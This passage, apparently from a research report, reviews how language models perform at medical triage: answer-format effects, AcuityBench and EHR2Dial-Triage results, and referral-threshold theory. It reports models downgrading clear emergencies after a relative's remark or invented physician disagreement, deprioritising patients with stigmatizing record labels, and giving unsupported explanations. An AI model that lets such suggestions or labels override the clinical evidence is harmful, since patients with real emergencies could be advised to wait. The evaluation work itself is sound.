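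This is a fair description of the gap between the test and normal use. But normal use might not have led to safer advice for the asthma patient. The version of the case with findings already contained the facts that a good follow-up question would bring out, including the number of inhaler doses, the peak flow and the carbon dioxide level, and ChatGPT Health still advised waiting in 13 of 16 answers. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* notes that the public no longer has access to the version of ChatGPT Health that was tested, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

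### Letters against free text

The most detailed challenge concerns the requirement that the model answer with a letter. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI and other companies in two studies. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

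For their first study, they used language models to write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction and tested five models. With an exam-style prompt like the original, the models chose the right level 63.6% of the time. With messages written as a patient might write them and no restrictions on the reply, they did so 70.1% of the time. The researchers then changed only the answer format for the asthma scenario, and each model answered 25 times in each format.

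| Model | Emergency care advised, forced letter | Emergency care advised, free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Given identical facts, three models scored between 0% and 24% when they had to answer with a letter and 100% when they could answer in their own words. No other restriction in the prompt, such as the ban on clarifying questions, had a comparable effect. On its own, this evidence might suggest that Ramaswamy and colleagues created the failure by requiring a letter. An early version of the paper reporting these results came close to that conclusion, and its title attributed triage failure to "evaluation format, not model capability".

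But the first study did not use the original cases. Its ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, which made the emergency much easier to recognise. The comparison of exam-style and patient-style messages also changed several things at once, including the model's general instructions.

The second study is the better test. The researchers gave six models the plain variant of each of the 60 original vignettes (a White man, no remark, no obstacle) in four formats. A physician who had not seen the models' answers compared the patient-style rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also assigned each free-text reply to a level from A to D.

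| Format | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact original prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free-text answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording, free-text answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here, requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look safer. Measured under-triage of emergencies was three times as high with patient wording and free-text answers as with the exact prompt, although overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points. The highest under-triage rate almost matches the original 51.6%, but this is a coincidence.

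### Why the two studies disagree

In the second study, the judges placed every free-text "miss" at level C, but most of the advice was more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical reply was that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. For asthma without findings, the advice was to be seen within hours, at urgent care or an emergency department.

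The four-letter scale has no level for "today". The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they usually rounded "today" down to "within 24 to 48 hours". When the models had to choose a letter for the same ketoacidosis message, they rounded up to D all 12 times.

In the first study's asthma scenario, the rounding went the other way. In free text, the models plainly advised seeking emergency care, but three of them usually picked a lower letter. So neither format is safer in general. When advice falls near the boundary between C and D, the measured rate depends on who rounds it and in which direction.

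The researchers give other reasons for the reversal. They wrote the first study's scenarios themselves and may have included phrases that hinted at the answer. One set of patient messages in that study also left out measurements, whereas every format in the second study contained the same facts. They have since withdrawn the suggestion that natural conversation restores performance, and the current title includes the phrase "not only model capability".

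They acknowledge a limit in their design. Each format produced a fresh reply, so a model asked for a letter may have recommended something different from what it recommended in prose. Separating changes in the recommendations from changes in how replies were scored would require scoring one fixed set of replies in several ways.

Even people find it difficult to score prose. The researchers gave a physician 24 replies, chosen to include many hard ones. The two judges agreed on only 13 of the 24, and the physician chose the same level as at least one of them on 14 of 23. In a second look at 15 contested replies, the physician's reading of what the model had literally advised matched at least one judge's every time. But the physician's own view of the right level fell within the range that Ramaswamy and colleagues accept on only 6 of the 15. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what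 the right medical advice was, not about what the replies said. The physician rated 20 of 23 replies as safe, but one person's opinion of a small, hand-picked sample cannot establish that the model's replies are safe.

About 60% of all free-text replies made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. This supports OpenAI's point about conversation. It also means a single-message free-text test scores the model's first reply as if it were the final advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so each model can ask its questions before anyone scores its recommendation. Such a test would be more informative than either format used so far.

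### How much of the original finding survives

Format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses, because other models did better when they also had to answer with a letter. On the asthma vignette with findings, the six models in the second study chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the exact original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. The six models also got both ketoacidosis vignettes right every time. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* reports that several other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies in the original set.

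Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that their emergency rates cover only the plain variant, on which ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergencies. That 25% is the right figure to compare with their 16.7%, but it makes ChatGPT Health look more accurate than it was. Of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case, ChatGPT Health got only the plain one right.

The symptoms-only asthma case is the weakest part of the original result. It accounts for 15 of the 33 misses, and the six other models also chose C for it in 8 of 12 answers to the exact prompt. The physician in the audit did not accept that the patient clearly needed an emergency department, since the patient could speak in full sentences after four doses from the inhaler. The three physicians in the original study disagreed, citing asthma guidelines. Their caution is easy to defend when an inhaler is failing after 12 hours,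 but a case on which competent physicians differ belongs with the borderline ones. Without it, ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 48 emergencies (37.5%), a rate that is still alarming and still based on two illnesses.

The additional variants matter much more for some models than for others. Given the exact prompts for all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all eight variants without a friend's or relative's remark, but in only one of the eight with a remark. Such a remark can therefore cause a model to miss a clear emergency, although ChatGPT Health showed no such effect. Tests of the plain variant alone, including the second study's main comparison, can miss this serious weakness.

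### Looking inside open models

If the answer format changes the result, it might do so while the model reads the case or only when the model chooses an answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for where the change occurs in three small models whose internal workings can be inspected: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion and with 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They used the same 60 cases with an earlier set of patient-style rewrites.

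The effect of format again depended on the model. With patient wording, answering in free text instead of letters raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% but lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen's fell by 6.7 points, which could be chance. The smaller Gemma had a problem with the answer key. In 14 cases it chose B, "see a doctor in the next few weeks", when C was correct, but it got all 14 right in free text. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which advice, its accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, almost the same as in free text.

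The researchers tested whether the models' internal activity contained information about urgency. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to distinguish the 28 cases for which emergency care was an acceptable answer from the other 32. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a case from the first group above one from the second, so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored between 95% and 100% while the models were processing the case description. The information needed to recognise urgency was evidently present, even in models that often gave the wrong answer.

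The signal was weaker just before the answer began. When the models had to answer with a letter, the probe scored 87% for the smaller Gemma, 84% for the larger one and 53% for Qwen, barely better than guessing. Activity at that point mostly reflected the multiple-choice instructions. The researchers conclude that format probably has its effect when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer.

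Their results fit that conclusion but don't prove it. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions came after the case, so the models had to process the case the same way in both formats. The signal also faded about as much before free-text answers, so fading alone cannot explain why the two formats gave different results. In the smaller Gemma, altering the internal features most closely linked to format changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

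## How dependable are current models at judging urgency?

The test of ChatGPT Health covered only one product, and its clear emergencies involved only two illnesses. In larger tests from 2026, leading models that had to pick one of four levels of urgency chose the right one in roughly three-quarters of clear cases, and the best of them missed almost no emergencies. The same models advised less urgent care when they answered in conversation. Their advice can also change when someone repeats the question, offers an opinion or adds a label to the patient's record. Many models sound as confident when they make a serious mistake as when they are right.

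### 914 cases from five sources

*AcuityBench*, published in May 2026, uses the same four letters as the ChatGPT Health test, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). Its cases come from five earlier collections.

| Source | Kind of case | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Conversations between a user and an AI model, mostly invented | 369 | 61 |
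| Reddit's r/AskDocs forum | Posts by real patients | 362 | 133 |
| ChatGPT Health test | Vignettes by clinicians | 78 | 0 |
| Patient portal messages | Invented messages with extracts from medical records | 60 | 18 |
| A 2015 test of symptom checkers | Short vignettes | 45 | 5 |

Twenty emergency physicians rated 667 of the cases, with five independently rating each one. They chose one letter, or two neighbouring letters if both seemed defensible. The other 247 cases, including all 78 from the ChatGPT Health test, kept their original labels, so none of them could count as disputed. In total, 527 cases were clear, with one correct letter, 170 were borderline, with two, and 217 were disputed, meaning the physicians disagreed too much for any answer to count as correct.

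In April the researchers gave each case to 12 models five times and scored the most common answer, choosing the more urgent answer in a tie. The models answered both by choosing a letter and in ordinary conversation. The table gives the results for the 527 clear cases.

| Model | Letter: correct | Letter: too urgent | Letter: not urgent enough | Conversation: correct | Conversation: too urgent | Conversation: not urgent enough |
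| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 7.7% | 7.1% | 71.9% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% | 18.2% | 2.5% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 67.7% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% | 14.2% | 8.5% | 77.2% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 8.4% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 2.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.1% | 18.2% | 5.7% | 74.4% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
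| DeepSeek V3.1 | 72.9% | 16.5% | 10.6% | 76.8% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 25.1% | 4.2% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 28.8% | 8.2% | 70.0% | 4.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 13.9% | 27.7% | 65.1% | 4.7% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56.2% | 26.8% | 17.1% | 66.8% | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 31.3% | 15.4% | 61.9% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model with letters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer dangerous errors. Out of 527 patients, Gemini's advice was not urgent enough for about 13, compared with about 37 for Opus. But Gemini's advice was too urgent for about 96, compared with 41 for Opus. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5-mini under-triaged nearly twice as many patients.

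Emergencies make up half of the clear cases (262 of 527), so a program that always answered D would be right 49.7% of the time and would never under-triage anyone. Llama 3.3 70B was only slightly more accurate, largely because it chose C for so many mild cases. A similar caution applies to *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, in which six models were 89.11% accurate overall. Half of its 50 vignettes called for immediate emergency care, and the models were generally good at those but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home.

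Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified 260 of the 262 emergencies in *AcuityBench*, while the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B missed 34.4%. Accuracy varied even more on the 180 clear Reddit posts by real patients, from 37.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Only 42 of those posts described emergencies, compared with 188 of the 250 clear HealthBench cases, so the Reddit posts also test whether a model can recognise a minor problem.

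In the borderline cases, 74% to 91% of answers fell within the range the physicians accepted, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent of the two acceptable levels about three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini chose the less urgent one 63% of the time. ChatGPT Health, which ran on GPT-5-mini, had also tended to choose the less urgent level.

### The same cases in conversation

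For the conversational test, the researchers let each model reply freely. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, then assigned the reply a letter for the urgency it conveyed. Under-triage rose for all 12 models and over-triage fell for all 12. For Claude Opus 4.7, the number of under-triaged patients rose from about 37 to about 135. (An appendix to the paper puts its conversational rate at 25.0% instead of 25.6%.)

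Average accuracy across the models was nearly the same with letters (70.6%) and in conversation (71.5%), but the errors shifted from mostly too urgent to mostly not urgent enough. Answers that were too urgent fell from 17.9% with letters to 4.7% in conversation, while answers that were not urgent enough rose from 11.5% to 23.8%. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time. Conversation therefore improved results for mild cases and worsened them for serious ones.

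In the emergencies, replies often began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor or going to urgent care, and later listed reasons to go to an emergency department. The judge had instructions to score the main recommendation, so it gave these replies a C. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found the same kind of rounding on a scale with no level for "today". Some of the increase in under-triage may therefore reflect the scale more than the advice.

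Bias in GPT-4.1's scoring is a less likely explanation. Two of the researchers scored 132 of the replies with the same rubric, without seeing GPT-4.1's scores. GPT-4.1 agreed with one researcher on 74.8% of replies and with the other on 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73.3%. When GPT-4.1 disagreed with a researcher, it did not consistently assign the lower level. An error rate of this size makes small differences between models meaningless, such as 14.0% versus 15.4%, but it cannot explain a jump from 7.1% to 25.6%.

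The letter prompt also defined C as a problem an outpatient clinic can deal with and D as one that needs a hospital's tests, monitoring or treatment. The conversational prompt gave no such definitions, and for the Reddit posts and HealthBench conversations it included no question about urgency. A model asked what a rash might be will often answer only that question. Such prompts are a fair test of a chatbot, since people do ask questions this way, but they measure whether a model mentions urgency unprompted as well as whether it can judge it.

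Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first of the 12 models on accuracy with letters but seventh on avoiding under-triage in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, ranked first in conversation on both accuracy and avoiding under-triage. A hospital or company that chose a chatbot by its scores on letters could easily pick one that does worse in conversation.

### When physicians disagree

More than a third of the posts by real patients (133 of 362) were among the 217 disputed cases. The physicians' agreement score, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.041 for the disputed cases and 0.863 for the cases that physicians settled.

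Disputed cases have no single correct urgency level, so the researchers compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread of the physicians' ratings. They pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of the pooled answers agreed on a single level in 91.2% of the disputed cases, while the physicians' ratings were comparably concentrated in only 8.3%. The models were also more cautious, rating these cases about a third of a level more urgent on average than the physicians did.

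This concentration is not necessarily a fault. A physician who saw the same case five times would probably give the same answer each time, so five answers from one model are not equivalent to five people's opinions. A patient also needs one recommendation, not a distribution. However, a patient given a firm answer may not realize that emergency physicians would have disagreed about it.

GPT-5.4 explained such disagreements well when the researchers showed it the physicians' ratings and asked it to. An emergency physician from outside the panel reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated its explanations 4.75 out of 5 on average, but agreed with the urgency level GPT-5.4 then chose in only 10 of them. In one case, a patient had unequal pupils after a head injury. For both the reviewer and GPT-5.4, the decision depended on whether the difference was new, since a newly enlarged pupil can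 mean bleeding in the skull. The reviewer would have sent the patient to an emergency department, but GPT-5.4 chose monitoring at home. The reviewer agreed with the panel's middle rating in only 6 of the 20 cases, so these results do not show that the model's judgement was worse than the panel's.

### Finding out by asking

All of these cases provide the facts in writing, whereas a triage nurse has to ask for them. EHR2Dial-Triage (Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tests how well models do this, using the records of 4,041 real emergency department visits. One model plays the nurse and sees the patient's age, sex, first vital signs and earlier diagnoses. A second model plays the patient, who can reveal the complaint, the level of pain, past illnesses and current medicines, but only if the record supports them. A checking program traces each statement back to the record. The nurse can ask up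 to ten questions, and the published scores cover 1,013 of the visits.

The 11 models that played the nurse had each learned about 19% of the available facts after two questions and about 53% after six. Their totals diverged only when the obvious topics ran out, and ranged from 58.1% to 68.0% after ten questions. Models that mixed specific questions about symptoms with open ones tended to learn more. Open questions let patients raise matters the nurse has not thought of, but the experiment did not vary the questions independently, so it cannot show that the open ones were the reason.

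The total number of facts a model collects is a rough measure of good questioning. Home medicines are the largest category of available facts, averaging 7.3 per visit, so a model can score well by getting the patient to list many medicines. The source records have no separate field for when a symptom began or whether it is getting worse, so a model gets little credit for asking about either, although both are often decisive in triage.

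In a second experiment, every model read the same finished conversation and chose an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. The models that had asked the best questions were not the most accurate at choosing the level.

| Model | Facts learned in ten questions | Weighted kappa with recorded ESI level | Under-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 68.0% | 0.05 | 62.1% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.7% | 0.12 | 40.5% |
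| GPT-5.6 | 66.1% | 0.40 | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.1% | 0.30 | 33.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.9% | 0.52 | 41.3% |

GLM-4.7-Flash gathered the most information about its patients, but the urgency levels it assigned agreed with the recorded levels barely more than chance would predict. Of all 11 models, Claude Fable 5 agreed best with the recorded levels, but it still under-triaged four in ten patients.

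These under-triage rates are much higher than those in *AcuityBench*, partly because the researchers deliberately included many urgent visits in this study. Nurses had put 47.6% of the 4,041 patients at level 1 or 2. If the scored visits had the same mix, a program that always answered "level 3" would match the nurse in 42.3% of cases and under-triage 47.6%. Three of the 11 models under-triaged more often than that. The nurses who set the recorded levels could also see the patient, unlike the models. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would under-triage in a hospital, but they can be used to compare the models.

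### Severe errors and stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues also counted errors of two or more levels. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer of these than several of the open models, and most of their under-triage was by a single level. The study's most serious error category covers patients whom nurses put at level 1 or 2 and the model put at 4 or 5. MedGemma made no such errors, but only because it never assigned level 4 or 5.

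For most models with at least ten severe errors, stated confidence in those errors was about as high as in correct answers, or higher. The researchers had each model score all five ESI levels and treated the highest score as its stated confidence. A nurse who reviewed only the low-confidence answers from such a model would miss many of its worst mistakes.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 did better, as they were less confident on average when they made a severe error. To use confidence as a warning, a hospital would need a cut-off that catches most severe errors without sending a large share of correct answers for review, and averages do not show whether one exists. In the ChatGPT Health test, a small average difference of this kind gave no useful warning.

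A model's explanations are not a dependable check either. Each model also wrote a short message telling the patient which level it had assigned and why. An automated evaluator judged that the conversation supported 66.0% of the clinical statements in GPT-5.6's messages, the highest share for any model, and 44.3% of those in Claude Fable 5's. Some of the unsupported statements may be harmless inferences, but a patient cannot tell which ones.

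### Asking the same question again

In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in only 4 of its 25 lettered answers to the same prompt, so the advice a patient received would have depended on chance.

Most published scores do not show this kind of variation. *AcuityBench* asks each question five times but reports the most common answer. Suppose a model correctly chooses D for an emergency 80% of the time and C the other 20%. The most common of five answers will be D with a probability of 94%, so the benchmark will nearly always count the case as correct, even though a patient who asks once has a one in five chance of bad advice.

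HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes a score designed to expose such variation. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria for each conversation. The criteria reward or penalise particular features of a reply, and emergency referral is one of the seven themes. Several physicians validated a separate set of 34 standard criteria for critical behaviour of this kind.

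HealthBench's ordinary score is the average score of a model's replies. For the worst-of-k score, a tester collects k replies to each conversation, keeps the lowest-scoring one, and averages those scores across conversations. When k is 1, this is the ordinary score. As k rises, the score can only stay the same or fall, and a larger fall means the model's replies vary more in quality.

The measure helps distinguish random errors from consistent ones. For example, two hypothetical models might each give safe advice in 90% of their replies to emergencies. The first fails at random, with a 10% chance of a bad reply for every patient. The second always gives safe advice for 90% of emergencies and never for the rest. With k set to 5, all five replies have to be safe, so the first model's score falls to 59% (0.9⁵) while the second's stays at 90%. Asking again could get a patient safe advice from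 the first model, but it would never help a patient whose illness the second model always gets wrong.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than the average and that models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context. The size of such a drop depends on k, the number of replies sampled per case. The first imaginary model would score only 19% with k set to 16, although its replies would be no more dangerous. A HealthBench score also combines many qualities of a reply, so a low score may reflect an omitted detail rather than unsafe advice. For triage, it would be clearer to count an emergency as caught only if all k replies sent the patient to hospital.

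### Rewording the case and adding opinions

People describe the same symptoms in different ways and often add someone else's opinion. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) varied how cases were described to GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Only 5.1% of each model's judgements about which problem was most urgent changed. In 5 of 40 cases containing a contradiction, however, GPT-5 dropped a correct judgement that the other three models kept. Emotional language also cut its overall score by 39%, the largest drop among the four.

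*AcuityBench* tested whether GPT-5.4 would change its urgency ratings when told that physicians had been split on a case. The test used 20 emergencies and 20 home-care cases on which the physicians had actually agreed completely. GPT-5.4 kept the right level for 18 of the home-care cases but only 14 of the emergencies. It moved five emergencies down to level C and one all the way to level A.

The researchers conclude that the facts of the case influenced the model more than the invented ratings did. This is true of most answers, but the six downgraded emergencies matter more for safety. The paper does not report how GPT-5.4 triaged the same 20 emergencies without the false ratings, but the model's overall results put an upper limit on how often it normally misses an emergency. Even if every clear case it under-triaged with letters had been an emergency, it would have missed only 17% of emergencies,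 compared with 30% when given the false ratings. Twenty cases are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a friend's or relative's remark had similarly swayed Claude Opus 4.6 in the ketoacidosis case.

Some instability comes from the tests themselves. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) examined models on medical exam questions that come with images. The models often kept their high scores without the images, and changed their answers when researchers just reordered the wrong options. They also produced confident explanations that did not support their answers. These results show that a model can score well on multiple-choice questions without using the evidence a clinician would need, although the questions did not test triage.

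*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with older machine-learning methods for emergency department triage. The language models were more robust to missing data and to patients who differed from those in the training data. This matters to a hospital deciding whether to replace an existing prediction tool, even if the language model has weaknesses of its own.

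### Labels in a patient's record

Emergency staff sometimes take patients less seriously if they visit often or have a psychiatric history. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center tested whether language models do the same, and published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. They used records from two American hospital systems, Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. When the patient summaries were neutral, all three models scored well above chance.

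The researchers then added a detail to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated. They tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons, Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. A history of frequent emergency visits worsened every model's choices at both hospitals, switching them to the healthier patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies switched the choice to the healthier patient in up to 9.5%. The results varied a good deal between models.

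Stigmatizing descriptions did more harm than neutral ones every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Alexander presents each pair of descriptions as two ways of saying the same thing, but the published examples also differ factually. One contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today has a higher risk of overdose and of serious infection in the blood or heart, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tone. But that higher risk is a medical reason to raise the patient's priority, so a model that lowers it is wrong on medical grounds too.

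The label about frequent visits is harder to interpret because frequent visitors might be less likely, on average, to deteriorate than other patients with the same vital signs. A model that had learned this would be right more often overall but would still misjudge the patients in this study, all of whom deteriorated. Even so, the experiment shows that a single line about past visits can outweigh the evidence of a patient's current illness.

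Adding a patient's race, language or insurance status did not cause consistent harm in Jarrett's study, but Lee and colleagues describe the sex and race bias they found in triage as pervasive. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) added 32 personal details to emergency records, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and also reported discriminatory changes in triage. The studies used different models and tasks, and only Jarrett's team is known to have checked the models' choices against what later happened to the patients. Jarrett advises hospitals to test each model against real outcomes before using it, because one model's bias is a poor guide to another's.

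### Newer models

The eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in *AcuityBench* are no longer those companies' most capable, and neither are GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the strongest models that Zhu and colleagues tested. But older models can stay in use for a long time, especially in products that rely on small, cheap ones.

Successive models give some reason to expect improvement. When both chose from lettered options, GPT-5.4 was barely more accurate than the older GPT-4.1 (77.2% against 76.8%), but it under-triaged 8.5% of patients instead of 14.8%. In conversation, GPT-5.4 under-triaged 17.8% of patients, compared with 26.0% for GPT-4.1. The pattern was less consistent across companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the older models tested, under-triaged fewer patients in conversation than GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.7 did.

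## Do models fail to recognize emergencies, or require too much certainty before referring?

A model can miss an emergency because it underestimates the risk, or because it estimates the risk well but still advises waiting. A different instruction may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a better model. On written cases, current models usually rate emergencies as riskier than other cases, and most of the capable ones refer more patients when the prompt describes a missed emergency as the worse mistake. But requiring too much certainty before referring explains only part of what went wrong with ChatGPT Health.

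### The referral threshold

Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a patient has an emergency. Whether it should refer the patient depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FN the harm from missing one (a false negative), and C_FP the harm from an unnecessary referral (a false positive). Both include every kind of harm, financial or otherwise.

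Advice to stay at home is a mistake only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. A referral is a mistake only if there is none, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The model should refer when staying at home has the higher expected cost:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the referral threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The table applies three cost ratios to the patient with a 40% risk, setting the smaller cost at 1.

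| Missed emergency : unnecessary referral | Threshold | Expected cost of staying home | Expected cost of referral | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:1 | 1 in 11 (9%) | 4.0 | 0.6 | Refer |
| 5:1 | 1 in 6 (17%) | 2.0 | 0.6 | Refer |
| 1:5 | 5 in 6 (83%) | 0.4 | 3.0 | Stay home |

Two physicians can therefore agree on the risk and still give opposite advice. A model that advises this patient to stay home may have estimated the risk correctly but applied the third ratio, which treats an unnecessary referral as five times worse than a missed emergency.

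Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out this approach for medicine. They use two thresholds because a doctor can also order a test. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a test is asking a question, which a yes-or-no referral rule leaves out.

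Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) explain in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* that the threshold should also be lower when treatment is more effective. That favours a low threshold for a treatable emergency such as ketoacidosis.

### ROC curves and calibration

Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but sends more people to hospital unnecessarily. A ROC curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate, the share of non-emergencies that the model refers, on the horizontal axis. A model's operating point is the pair of rates it actually produces. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, model A has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and model B has 20% sensitivity and a 6.3% false-alarm rate.

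The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen emergency than to a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, a model can score well while its probabilities are badly wrong. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every probability by ten. The ranking stays the same, but a patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 4% risk. If a missed emergency is considered ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold for referring is 9%, and that patient would wrongly stay at home. The threshold formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of patients given a 40% probability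 have an emergency.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a score that takes the cost ratio into account. Net benefit is the number of true positives per patient, minus the number of false positives per patient multiplied by C_FP / C_FN. At 10:1, each false positive therefore cancels a tenth of a true positive:

- Model A: 45/1,000 − (95/1,000 × 1/10) = 0.0355
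- Model B: 10/1,000 − (60/1,000 × 1/10) = 0.004

Model A does as much good as a test that finds 35.5 emergencies per 1,000 patients and makes no unnecessary referrals. The equivalent figure for Model B is four per 1,000.

| Policy | Net benefit at 10:1 | At 5:1 | At 1:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.0355 | 0.026 | −0.05 |
| Model B | 0.004 | −0.002 | −0.05 |
| Refer everyone | −0.045 | −0.14 | −0.90 |
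| Refer no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 1:1 the two models tie, as they did on accuracy, because accuracy also gives missed emergencies and false alarms equal weight. At 5:1, following model B is slightly worse than referring no one. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so readers who disagree about how to weigh the two errors can each find the result for their own ratio.

### Asking for the risk and the decision separately

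In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Khurram Yamin, Christopher Kelly, Bryan Wilder and Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, applied these ideas to the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed. They reused all 16 variants of each original vignette. Their main analysis left out the 384 variants for which physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 48 hours. Of the remaining 576, 64 were emergencies.

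The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now. This question did not mention costs or what would happen next.
2. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same case and asked for a yes or no on going to the emergency department.
3. They fitted a curve relating the probabilities to the decisions, found the probability at which the model switched from no to yes, and converted it to a cost ratio. A model that switches at 20%, for example, behaves as though a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary referral.
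4. They repeated the yes-or-no question with seven stated cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the switching point moved to match.

They did this for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning (the work a model does before it answers), making 18 configurations.

The models were very good at ranking emergencies above other cases, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. ChatGPT Health's published answers caught 48% of the emergencies and had a false-alarm rate of about 10%. When the prompt gave no cost ratio, the other models caught 94% to 100% and had false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. The researchers concluded that the differences came mostly from how the models traded missed emergencies against false alarms, and much less from their ability to recognise an emergency.

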